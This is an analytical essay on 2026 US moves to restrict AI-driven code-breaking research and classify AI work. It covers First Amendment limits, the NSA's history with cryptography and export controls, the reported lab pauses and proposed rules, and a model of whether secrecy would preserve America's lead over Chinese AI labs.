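An official who explained why a paper was worrying and asked for a month's delay would almost certainly be acting lawfully. If a Commerce Department official made the same request and mentioned the laboratory's pending export licence, that would probably be coercion. The NSA's interest in AI code-breaking research falls somewhere between these examples. The agency doesn't regulate AI companies, but other parts of the government do, so a company might reasonably interpret a polite request as a threat.

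It is also hard to say when officials may warn people about prosecution. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press says *Bantam Books* might forbid officials from threatening to refer journalists for prosecution over government secrets. But the decision left officials some room to consult people privately before bringing a genuine case, so they might be allowed to warn someone accurately about an existing law.

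A laboratory has a weaker First Amendment claim when officials ask it to stop research than when they ask it not to publish. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson stressed in *Vullo* that coercion alone doesn't violate the First Amendment, because the government coerces people whenever it enforces a law. A laboratory that cancelled a training run under pressure would have to show that the run was a form of expression, or that officials wanted to prevent it from publishing the results. If it could show neither, it would do better to argue that no statute gave the officials the power to stop the run.

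Few of these cases would reach a judge. A company that depends on the government's goodwill is unlikely to sue, and its researchers would struggle to prove that it shelved their paper because of government pressure, since companies often shelve papers for commercial reasons. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users who complained of government pressure on the platforms similarly lost because they could not sufficiently connect the platforms' decisions to the officials.

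### The measures ranked by legal risk

From safest to weakest, the measures rank roughly as follows:

1. **A request with no threat behind it.** The laboratory can refuse, so there is nothing for a court to strike down.
2. **Secrecy agreements for people who choose to work with government secrets.** *Snepp* directly supports these.
3. **Taking weights or methods under a clear statute and paying for them.** The Constitution allows this, and most of the argument would be about the price.
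4. **A statute controlling the release of weights, with clear criteria, short deadlines and review by a court.** It could survive even if weights are speech.
5. **A law punishing the publication of a few narrowly defined findings, such as working attacks on critical systems.** It would face strict scrutiny, but the government could point to a specific danger.
6. **A born-secret law for all frontier AI research.** It would cover a great deal of harmless speech, and researchers could not easily tell what was illegal. Injunctions under it would also have to meet something like Stewart's test.
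7. **A ban on publication without a statute, or threats to the same effect.** The government would probably lose on both free speech and lack of authority.

The law is least certain for the measures in the middle of this list. No court has decided whether model weights are speech, whether running an AI experiment is speech, whether *Snepp* covers secrets that a private company created, or whether the government must compensate a company it bars from using its own model. The Supreme Court has never reviewed an injunction against a scientific paper. If it held that weights are speech and that controls on them are based on content, the fourth measure would face the same strict scrutiny as the fifth.

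## The 2026 restrictions on AI code-breaking research

In late 2026 the NSA asked leading American AI companies to stop using their models to look for weaknesses in encryption, and began to consider requiring security clearances for such work. The agency has tried to restrain civilian research on codes before, with little lasting success. The new efforts are easier to justify because they are meant to keep attacks on codes from spreading, whereas the earlier ones were mostly directed at strong codes themselves.

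### The NSA and academic cryptography

Until the 1970s, governments had cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, largely to themselves. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two researchers at Stanford, published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers set up a secret channel over an open line. British government mathematicians had already discovered it in secret. In 1977 three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described RSA, a practical system based on the idea.

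In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, an engineers' association that was about to hold a symposium on cryptography, warning that publishing such work could break arms export rules. Reporters at *Science* found out that Meyer worked for the NSA, which said he had written on his own initiative. Stanford's lawyer was willing to defend Martin Hellman, a cryptographer there, but worried about his students. Hellman therefore presented two students' papers himself while they stood beside him, and nobody prosecuted him.

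In April 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had applied for a patent on an encryption device. His chancellor protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within about two months. A group of private inventors in Seattle received a similar order that spring for a voice scrambler, and the government did not lift that order until the autumn.

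Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then made his case in public, which was unusual for the head of such a secretive agency. In a January 1979 speech, he warned that open research could help foreign governments improve their own codes and find weaknesses in American ones. He thought Congress might need to restrict some publications. In 1981, a study group of academics and officials instead recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. Davida, a member, dissented. The next year, Inman warned scientists that Congress might impose something harsher if they refused to cooperate.

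Congress never did. Authors could ignore the NSA's comments, the agency seldom asked for changes, and the scheme faded as the field grew. By then cryptography was also international. In January 1987, at the US Army's request, the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on a method of proving one's identity that three Israeli researchers had already presented at conferences. The government withdrew the order within days, reportedly with the NSA's help.

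### The export controls of the 1990s

The government had more power over products than over papers. Its export rules treated strong encryption software as a weapon, and for much of the 1990s companies could generally export only products with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A computer that tests a million a second can try them all in 13 days, and a hundred computers need about three hours. In 1995 a French researcher used spare machines to break a message that the Netscape browser had encrypted with a 40-bit key. It took eight days.

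The Clinton administration also promoted the Clipper chip, an NSA design that would have let people use strong encryption while the government held copies of the keys, but hardly anyone wanted it. Meanwhile, officials told Congress that they couldn't break the encryption already in use. The cr.yp.to blog (2022) quotes the NSA's deputy director, William Crowell, at a 1997 hearing about DES, the government's standard cipher, which had 56-bit keys. He pointed out that 78,000 computers had taken 96 days to break one message. The blog criticizes the NSA for not admitting how much faster purpose-built hardware would be. In 1998, a civil liberties group built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in about 56 hours.

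The government lifted most of the controls in January 2000. American companies had been losing business to foreign competitors, free encryption software was widely available, and Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit threatened the licensing rules. The controls also did some lasting harm. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the weak keys designed for export in the 1990s.

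This history is discouraging for anyone who wants to control cryptography today, but it isn't conclusive. A Frankfurt bank that obtained strong American encryption in 1995 became safer, and the main loser was the NSA, which found the bank's messages harder to read. But if the bank's enemies learn of a new way to break its encryption, only attackers and spies benefit.

### What the companies found

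The 2026 discoveries concern public-key systems, which protect web traffic, banking and software updates. In RSA, a website publishes a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone can use the large number to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the primes. The primes are easy to find when the number is small. For example, 3,233 is 53 × 61. RSA-2048, a common version, uses a number of about 617 digits, and nobody has published a method that could find its factors in a realistic amount of time. The other common family, elliptic-curve cryptography, depends on a different problem.

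Anthropic and OpenAI wrote in their joint statement that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. A software update can't fix such a flaw in a cipher, so people have to replace the cipher or at least use larger keys. The companies have not named the affected systems.

OpenAI and Anthropic apparently have not broken RSA-2048. The Financial Times reported this on 3 December, citing two anonymous sources, according to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). VandeHei wrote for Axios, without naming his sources, that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

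Both reports could easily be true. By the usual estimate, breaking RSA-2048 takes about 2^112 steps, or 5 × 10^33. An AI data centre with 100,000 chips might manage 10^20 steps a second, so breaking one key would take it 1.6 million years. If a discovery cut the work by a factor of a million, the cipher would still be unbroken, but the same data centre could break one key in about 20 months. These figures are only illustrative, because the real ones are secret and the steps in factoring a number don't correspond neatly to a chip's operations.

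Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the NSA suggested larger versions of existing systems, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap where operators can't upgrade yet. That would be bad advice if the agency knew of an attack that made RSA easy to break at any size. But its guidance was mainly for government systems and their contractors, and the NSA did not say in it that anyone had broken or weakened a particular algorithm. However, Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reported that Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been "briefed on something". Prince told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was at risk.

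The replacement is post-quantum cryptography, a set of systems designed to resist quantum computers. Several of the new standards rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November Anthropic published AI-discovered results about some lattice schemes, and many people assumed these had alarmed the government. The two companies have since said that the secret weaknesses are unrelated and don't affect the new standards.

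Unlike the secret results, Anthropic published the lattice results, after showing them to the government and a group of outside cryptographers. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT and a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, explained that this was safe because the new attack would need a quantum computer of "astronomical proportions" to threaten systems in use today (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*).

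### From private talks to public warnings

VandeHei dates the private talks to the summer of 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models, that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics of breaking codes. The administration then asked them to pause.

Most of what is known about the pauses comes from anonymous sources. Two people told Reuters, in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all stopped AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One of them said that Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October. Google's work effectively stopped in November. The sources gave no date for OpenAI, but *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) notes that The Information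 had reported OpenAI's pause on 30 November.

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. Faisal (2026) notes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that neither company nor the NSA had publicly confirmed or denied the request.

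The accounts don't fully agree. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether every company had paused, while Reuters's sources said that all three had. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, wrote that the agency told the laboratories to stop, while Reuters and Axios reported that it asked them to. The wording matters because a request that carried a threat might have been unlawful coercion, but nobody has reported what officials said. Anthropic also published its lattice results more than a month into its reported pause, which is odd. Perhaps it had finished that work earlier, or the pause covered only attacks on older systems.

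On 2 December, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (which helps protect civilian networks) and the Office of the National Cyber Director warned publicly that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but said the discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately urged the operators of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Eight companies, including Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and the three AI developers, backed a faster move.

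The NSA's warning was alarming but gave few details. Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, pointed out that the agency did not specify which systems were affected. One mathematician told her that such warnings from the agency were "quite rare". Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic-curve cryptography, fell sharply, though there was no public evidence that anyone could use the findings to steal from a bitcoin wallet. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a report that British officials had confirmed an undisclosed discovery but saw "no immediate threat". Other experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still upgrade quickly.

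On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI issued the joint statement confirming that the weaknesses were real. They said that they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, had restricted access to the findings, and were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They also moved up the replacement of their own encryption to the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. They did not mention a pause. The White House promoted the statement alongside one from Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described this as a coordinated effort to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings.

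The Axios and Reuters reports followed on 6 December. The next day, Wheatley and Faisal still described the NSA as only considering the new rules.

### The proposed rules

According to Reuters's two sources, the NSA has shared its proposals with AI companies. They include:

- security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work;
- a first look for the NSA at any significant finding from AI-backed code-breaking;
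- limits on the ability of commercial users to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms with AI models.

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply, or which agency would enforce them and how. The Commerce Department, which has usually restricted the spread of American cryptography, did not immediately respond to Reuters. Reuters noted that the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

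How the restrictions apply depends largely on their definitions, which nobody has published. Suppose a university professor wants to use a commercial model to test a new cipher for flaws. The professor doesn't work in the AI industry, so the clearance rule might not apply. The model might refuse to help, or the AI company might have to report any flaw to the NSA before the professor could publish it. If the cipher is only a proposal that nobody uses, the reason for telling the NSA first is unclear.

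The small team that the New York Times described would be the easiest part to give a legal basis, because the NSA could give the company a classified contract. Requiring clearances for people without such a contract would probably need a new statute.

The clearance rule would cause particular trouble for foreign cryptographers. A source cited in *消息称美国国家安全局拟对 AI 密码学研究实施大范围限制* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Reuters report, warned that some of them could have their own results classified and be unable to read them. Companies would have to ask for exemptions or give the work to American staff. The sources also said that AI researchers and cryptographers were frustrated by the pauses.

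### Who should decide

On a podcast broadcast on 6 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said officials were right to decide that it was up to them how such work proceeds and "who sees what when". He described encryption as a special case because the government's interest in it is so strong, so his view may not extend to other AI research.

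A good argument for Altman's position is that the NSA can judge how much damage a weakness would do better than the AI company that finds it. The agency knows which military systems depend on a cipher, how long they would take to replace, and perhaps whether a foreign government has already found the same flaw. But this knowledge doesn't entitle the agency to decide alone, and Altman did not say who should check its decisions. His company also had an interest in staying on good terms with the officials who review its models.

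One fear among intelligence officials, according to VandeHei, is that China might steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. The companies largely police their own security. The risk is serious because a spy who steals a working attack doesn't need to understand how anyone found it. A pause helps by preventing new discoveries that could be stolen. But it doesn't protect earlier discoveries, and a thief who stole the model itself could restart the research.

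Goldwasser supports closer coordination with security agencies and careful disclosure when a finding threatens systems in use, but she opposes slowing the research. Cryptographers trust a system because skilled people have tried for years to break it and failed, so stopping the attempts would remove the reason for trusting it. She also doubts that mathematical discoveries can be kept inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as her article discloses, but her account of how cryptographers build confidence in a system is standard in the field. Anthropic and OpenAI quoted her argument approvingly in their joint statement, so they are probably not entirely happy with the pause.

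Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the NSA's approach was bound to fail because foreign AI companies could do the same research without restriction, and nobody can monopolise a mathematical discovery. One source added that Anthropic had already been paused for nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. That comparison is a bit loose, because models that are 90 days behind in general ability may not be 90 days behind in code-breaking. Soghoian is probably right that the secret can't last, but the government may only need to keep it until the most important systems have new encryption.

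The stronger objection to the pause is that it stops the work that produced the warning. If the companies had not tested their models on cryptography, the government would have had no discoveries to announce on 2 December, and banks would still be working to their old timetables. Further attacks on RSA may now add little, because everyone has already been told to replace it. Testing the post-quantum systems that will replace it is still useful, because it would be much better to find a hidden flaw in 2027 than after the whole internet has switched. A sensible pause would cover attacks on the old systems and let tests of the new ones continue. Nobody has reported whether the NSA's pause makes that exception.

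### An agency that both makes and breaks codes

The NSA protects American communications and listens to foreign ones. NSA's *Research Overview* describes the agency's mathematicians as supporting both missions. These missions can conflict because Americans and foreigners often use the same ciphers. An agency that sees every new weakness first could warn the public or secretly use the weakness for spying.

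While designing DES in the 1970s, IBM's designers discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and made DES resistant to it. The NSA, which already knew of the attack, asked them to keep it secret, and they did. Two Israeli researchers published it around 1990. The NSA thus helped to protect DES users from an attack they had never heard of, but it also pushed for the short keys that later made DES easy to break by trying every key.

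The NSA's later record is worse. The Intercept's *A Redaction Re-visited: NSA Targeted the Two Leading Encryption Chips* (2016) cites a 2010 memo, leaked by former contractor Edward Snowden, that described a decade-long "aggressive, multipronged effort to break widely used internet encryption technologies". Bohannon's *Breach of Trust* reported that the agency might also have deliberately weakened a mathematical standard used in personal computers around the world, and that the revelations led some American mathematicians to question their ties to the agency.

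Keeping a flaw secret for spying is also risky because the secret can leak. The NSA used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years without telling the company. Hackers obtained the agency's tool for exploiting it and published the tool in April 2017. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, after a warning from the NSA, but many organisations had not installed it. In May the WannaCry attack used the flaw to shut down computers around the world, including many in British hospitals.

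In 2026 the NSA has so far behaved mostly like a defender. It told people to replace the vulnerable systems, and according to VandeHei it did so sooner than the companies had expected. An agency that only wanted to exploit the weaknesses would have kept quiet. This is good evidence of how the NSA treated these findings, but weaker evidence of how it would treat the next ones, because under a first-look rule the public might never learn of them. VandeHei also argues that no other federal agency has the skills and staff to handle an encryption emergency. If so, the NSA has to be involved, but another body with access to the findings could still decide when to release them.

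### Why a flaw in a cipher is different

The case for temporary secrecy is much stronger for a flaw in a widely used cipher than for a new way of training AI models. An attacker could use the flaw much sooner, and a training method has thousands of harmless uses.

Defenders can also stop an attack without knowing how it works. A bank can replace RSA because the NSA tells it to, without seeing the mathematics behind the attack. But a training method is useless to a scientist who isn't allowed to see its details.

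Most importantly, a cipher flaw stops endangering new messages once people stop using the cipher, which gives the secrecy a natural end. Officials would have no comparable way to tell when a training method had become safe to publish, and they could always argue that a rival might still benefit from it.

The end date might still be far off. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing their own encryption by mid-2027. Under an executive order that President Trump signed in June, federal agencies must change how their most important systems exchange keys by 2030, how they sign data by 2031, and everything else by 2035. If the government kept the weaknesses secret until the slowest agency was ready, it would be relying on foreign laboratories not to find them for more than eight years. Those laboratories seem very likely to find them sooner, because two American companies separately found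 weaknesses within months. Waiting until banks, hospitals and the main internet companies have switched would be more realistic, and a fixed date would give them a reason to hurry.

Old messages are harder to protect. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, and changing the cipher won't protect what they have copied. Keeping the attack secret for longer would give some of those messages time to lose their value. A credit card number expires within a few years, but a medical record or an informant's name can stay sensitive for decades, longer than the attack could realistically be kept secret.

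## Whether secrecy would preserve a lead over rivals

A flaw in a cipher has to stay secret only until people have replaced the cipher. Those who want to classify AI research more broadly usually have a longer contest in mind, in which the United States has to stay ahead of China for years. Their strongest argument has five premises:

1. The American lead rests on information, such as training methods and weights.
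2. Without classification, that information would soon reach Chinese laboratories.
3. Classification would stop most of the leaks.
4. Chinese laboratories could not soon discover the same things themselves.
5. Secrecy would cost American laboratories less time than it gained them.

The argument holds only if all five premises are true. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all were true would be about one in three. They aren't fully independent, so the real figure is probably somewhat higher.

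### How large the lead is

Estimates of the American lead over Chinese AI models have shrunk since late 2022, when some experts put it at three years or more, according to Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* The estimate fell to months when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, and the lead seemed to shrink to weeks in July 2026 after new releases from Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

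China was more than a few weeks behind the United States in AI. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that when the British and American governments tested Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, on hacking tasks, it scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire estimated that China was six to eight months behind.

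Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives the most transparent measurement of the gap between open-weight and proprietary models. He counts the days between the release of a model's weights and the earlier release of the first public proprietary model with the same score on a common index. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. Anyone quoting a gap should therefore say when they measured it.

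Raschka counts only public models. Adding the America First Policy Institute's estimate that unreleased American models were about two months ahead of public ones would raise the gap to roughly five months, although Chinese laboratories have unreleased models too. Other estimates are similar. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported a four-month figure from Mozilla, and 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of a Washington think tank's report, gives 3 to 12 months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects that chip controls and a crackdown on copying could widen the gap to as much as nine months.

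The gap may be smaller in the areas that worry governments most. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), an American developer reported in September that a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete hacking tools about as well as Mythos Preview. The committee says developers had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. It concluded that nobody could still assume a safe six-month lead in hacking. Five months is close to six, but Zhipu published the new model's weights, so anyone can use it.

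The lead over rivals is roughly three to eight months. That is worth having, but secrecy would have to work quickly to protect it.

### Whether the lead rests on information

Classification can hide information, but an AI laboratory's lead also comes from its chips, money and staff.

The case that information matters most has become stronger. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), his colleague Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 computing operations to train.

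A training run of 10^26 operations would take 30,000 H100 chips a little over three months if they ran at 40% of their rated speed. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $140 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). Much of that money goes on serving customers, but a good deal probably pays for experiments, including failed ones. The best reason to think that training methods deserve protection is that a rival who stole the finished method could skip the experiments and pay only for the final run.

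Still, Kaplan also describes computing power as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, and some methods are of little use without it. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a design called mixture of experts might make training only 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations, but four times as efficient at 10^25. Stealing a method of this kind would hardly help a small group, but it would greatly help Alibaba, the sort of rival that classification is supposed to stop.

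In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, one ten-millionth of 10^26, so the ratio might not hold at the frontier. If it does, a laboratory's most valuable secret could be something as mundane as how it filters web pages. However, all of the gains in the study came from published work, which rivals could use without stealing anything.

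Chinese companies also need chips. The White House has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that Chinese companies are becoming more reliant on American technology, and that the best response is to cut off their access to American computing power. Export controls can do that without classifying research. The first premise is therefore about half true, because methods matter a great deal but classifying them would not restrict access to chips.

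### How secrets leak

The claim that AI secrets leak without classification is easier to accept. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, divide China's AI abilities into those it develops at home and those it gets from the United States. The second group comes through channels such as smuggled chips, espionage, returning researchers, and distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers.

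Distillation has been the most visible way for AI capabilities to reach rivals. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, collects Anthropic's allegations against four Chinese companies, which involve at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes 28.8 million of the exchanges, made in about six weeks, to people linked to Alibaba. Another of the companies, MiniMax, reportedly switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

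No outside party has verified these counts, and they don't show how much the copying helped. On an index that combines more than 50 tests, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November. The Alibaba campaign took place in 2026, so it can't explain the narrowing. SCSP acknowledges real Chinese engineering gains and warns that test scores can't distinguish those gains from the effects of copying.

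Classifying the training methods would not stop distillation unless the government also kept the model away from paying customers. According to McGuire, however, distillation recovers only part of the training process, and a company still needs computing power for the rest.

### Whether classification would stop the leaks

Classification could do more about leaks through people, but it did not stop them even at Los Alamos, where the army guarded the site, censored the mail and kept the laboratory's existence secret. At least four people there passed information to the Soviet Union: Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer. Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team, gave a courier a description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, more than a month before the first test. The Soviet Union exploded a close copy on 29 August 1949.

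In 1951 the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that spies had saved the Soviet programme at least 18 months. Historians usually say one or two years. The American monopoly lasted just over four years. On the committee's estimate, it would have lasted about five and a half without the spies, so they shortened it by roughly a quarter.

The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, which supporters of classification could reasonably call a partial success, but most of that time was probably due to the difficulty of mining uranium and building reactors. The Soviet Union received Klaus Fuchs's description of the bomb very early and could not use it until it had plutonium. A Chinese company that obtained a training method could use it as soon as it had chips available.

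Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the British counterpart of the NSA, discovered public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, and nobody leaked it before the agency told the public in December 1997. But the secret belonged to a small group of career civil servants with no customers and little reason to change jobs, whereas a frontier AI laboratory has thousands of staff whom competitors constantly try to hire. Classification would probably delay leaks through people by a year or more, though it would not reliably stop them, and it would barely affect leaks through a model's answers.

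### How soon rivals would find it themselves

GCHQ kept its discovery of public-key cryptography secret for decades, but outside researchers who didn't know about the British work made the same discovery within a few years. James Ellis of GCHQ showed in January 1970 that public-key cryptography was possible in principle. Clifford Cocks, a new recruit, worked out a practical method in November 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in early 1974. Diffie and Hellman published something very like Williamson's method in November 1976. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman arrived at Cocks's method, now known as RSA, in April 1977, about 41 months after he did.

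In the Nth Country Experiment, which began in May 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked young physicists with new doctorates and no access to secrets to design a nuclear weapon from public sources. Three took part in all. When they wanted to run an experiment, they described it, and laboratory staff calculated what would have happened. They rejected the simplest type of bomb as too easy and chose a plutonium design like the one dropped on Nagasaki. By April 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a credible design.

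The young physicists knew that a bomb was possible, which gave them a large advantage over the Manhattan Project. Keeping a method secret protects much less once everyone knows that some method works.

A quantum algorithm that Google withheld in 2026 stayed secret for only a few days, according to Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs*. In March, Google announced that a quantum computer could break a common form of elliptic-curve encryption with only 1,175 logical qubits, the error-corrected units in which such machines calculate. Experts had thought it would take at least 20 times as many. To prevent misuse, Google published a zero-knowledge proof instead of the algorithm. Such a proof shows that you know something without revealing it. The proof was also faulty. A team led by the computer scientist Keegan Ryan used it to "prove" false claims,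 and Google corrected it in April.

No harm seems to have followed, because the best quantum computers had fewer than 100 logical qubits in July. But Google had announced the number of qubits, which showed every specialist how much improvement was possible. An AI company likewise shows its rivals what is possible whenever it releases a model with a surprising new ability. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 and hid both the training method and the model's raw reasoning. About four months later, DeepSeek released R1 with a paper explaining its training method. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of some distillation from OpenAI's models, but the paper also described a method that worked.

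Rediscovery may take longer in some cases. A method that only helps in very large runs needs expensive experiments to find, and the failed attempts leave no public trace. A company could also use a method internally without releasing any model that reveals it. But the estimate Scher cites suggests that many methods need only small experiments, and Anthropic and OpenAI found the encryption weaknesses separately. Rediscovery within a year seems a sensible default assumption for a training method, with a wide margin of error.

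### What secrecy would cost the leader

The most obvious effect of classification would be a loss of staff, since a citizenship rule alone could remove hundreds of researchers from a large laboratory. Those who stayed would also learn less from each other. At Los Alamos, General Groves wanted each group to know only its own part of the project. Oppenheimer insisted on a weekly meeting where scientists from different groups could discuss the whole bomb, because people working on one part often solved problems in another. The meetings probably helped the laboratory finish sooner, but they also let the spies among its staff learn more about the bomb. An AI laboratory under classification would face the same choice between speed and secrecy.

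The GCHQ case shows another drawback of secrecy. Britain successfully kept public-key cryptography secret but gained almost nothing from doing so. The agency had little use for it with the computers of the 1970s and could not share the idea with British companies. Americans patented it, built businesses on it and found most of its uses.

The time a frontier laboratory would lose is hard to estimate. A 10% slowdown would set it back 1.2 months a year, and a 25% slowdown three months. AI itself may reduce this delay. McCandlish expects models to take on more of the research into algorithms, and a laboratory where models did most of the work would need fewer people with clearances and could limit its secrets to a smaller group. This is the best reason to expect classification to work better in 2030 than it would have in 2020. But rivals with capable models could also rediscover those secrets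 faster, so the net effect isn't clear.

### A simple model of the gain

A simple formula shows how these premises fit together. Suppose an American laboratory has a new training method that gives it a lead until a rival obtains it. Let:

- *j* be the months until the method leaks without classification;
- *k* be the months until it leaks with classification;
- *r* be the months until the rival discovers it independently;
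- *d* be the months that secrecy costs the American laboratory.

The rival gets the method through a leak or by discovering it, whichever comes first. The lead is therefore the smaller of *j* and *r* without classification, and the smaller of *k* and *r* with it. The gain from classification, in months, is:

> gain = min(*k*, *r*) − min(*j*, *r*) − *d*

As an illustration, suppose that the method would leak after 3 months if unclassified and after 18 months if classified, and that secrecy would delay the leader's own research by 2 months. These numbers are not estimates.

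| Rival discovers it after | Lead without classification | Lead with classification | Cost to the leader | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | 2 months | −2 months |
| 6 months | 3 months | 6 months | 2 months | 1 month |
| 24 months | 3 months | 18 months | 2 months | 13 months |

With these assumptions, classification breaks even if the rival needs five months. It can gain at most 13 months, however slow the rival is, because the method leaks after 18 months.

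The result is sensitive to how much classification slows the leader's own research. A 25% slowdown lasting 18 months would raise *d* to 4.5. The one-month gain in the middle row would become a loss of 1.5 months, and the 13-month gain would fall to 10.5. If the rival can copy the ability from the model's answers, classification doesn't delay the leak, so *k* equals *j* and the leader loses *d* months.

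The measured gap between American and Chinese models is roughly the smaller of *j* and *r*, because Chinese laboratories already benefit from leaks. A gap of three to eight months therefore means that independent discovery takes at least that long, but it could take much longer, so the gap should not be used as a value for *r*.

The case for classification depends mainly on how much Chinese progress relies on American leaks. If that progress is mostly homegrown, *r* is close to the measured gap, and classification would gain three months at best on the assumptions above. If it depends mostly on leaks, *r* could be a year or two, and classification looks far better. The evidence on distillation and chips suggests substantial dependence, but much of it is on things that classifying research would not cut off.

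The formula also covers only one secret at a time, but a laboratory makes many discoveries, and the drawbacks of secrecy apply to all of them, including those that turn out to be useless. It also gives a month of lead the same value whenever it comes. Someone who expects a decisive breakthrough within two years would value a few months of lead very highly, even if secrecy had considerable drawbacks.

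### How rivals might respond

A rival may notice the secrecy. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, looked through Western journals for articles on nuclear fission and found that American and British scientists had stopped publishing them. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to build one. If leading American AI researchers stopped publishing and their employers started advertising for people with security clearances, Chinese officials could draw a similar conclusion without a spy.

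Secrecy can also make a rival fear a lead that doesn't exist. In the late 1950s American analysts, who could see little of the Soviet missile programme, forecast that the Soviets would have hundreds of long-range missiles by the early 1960s. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, they estimated that the Soviets had between 10 and 25 launchers. By then the United States had begun a large missile programme of its own.

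A visible lead can also provoke a rival. Stalin put the Soviet bomb programme on an emergency footing two weeks after the United States destroyed Hiroshima. A well-hidden lead in AI might provoke China less than a public demonstration would. The worst case is probably a lead that everyone knows about but no outsider can measure, and a classified American programme would very likely create one.

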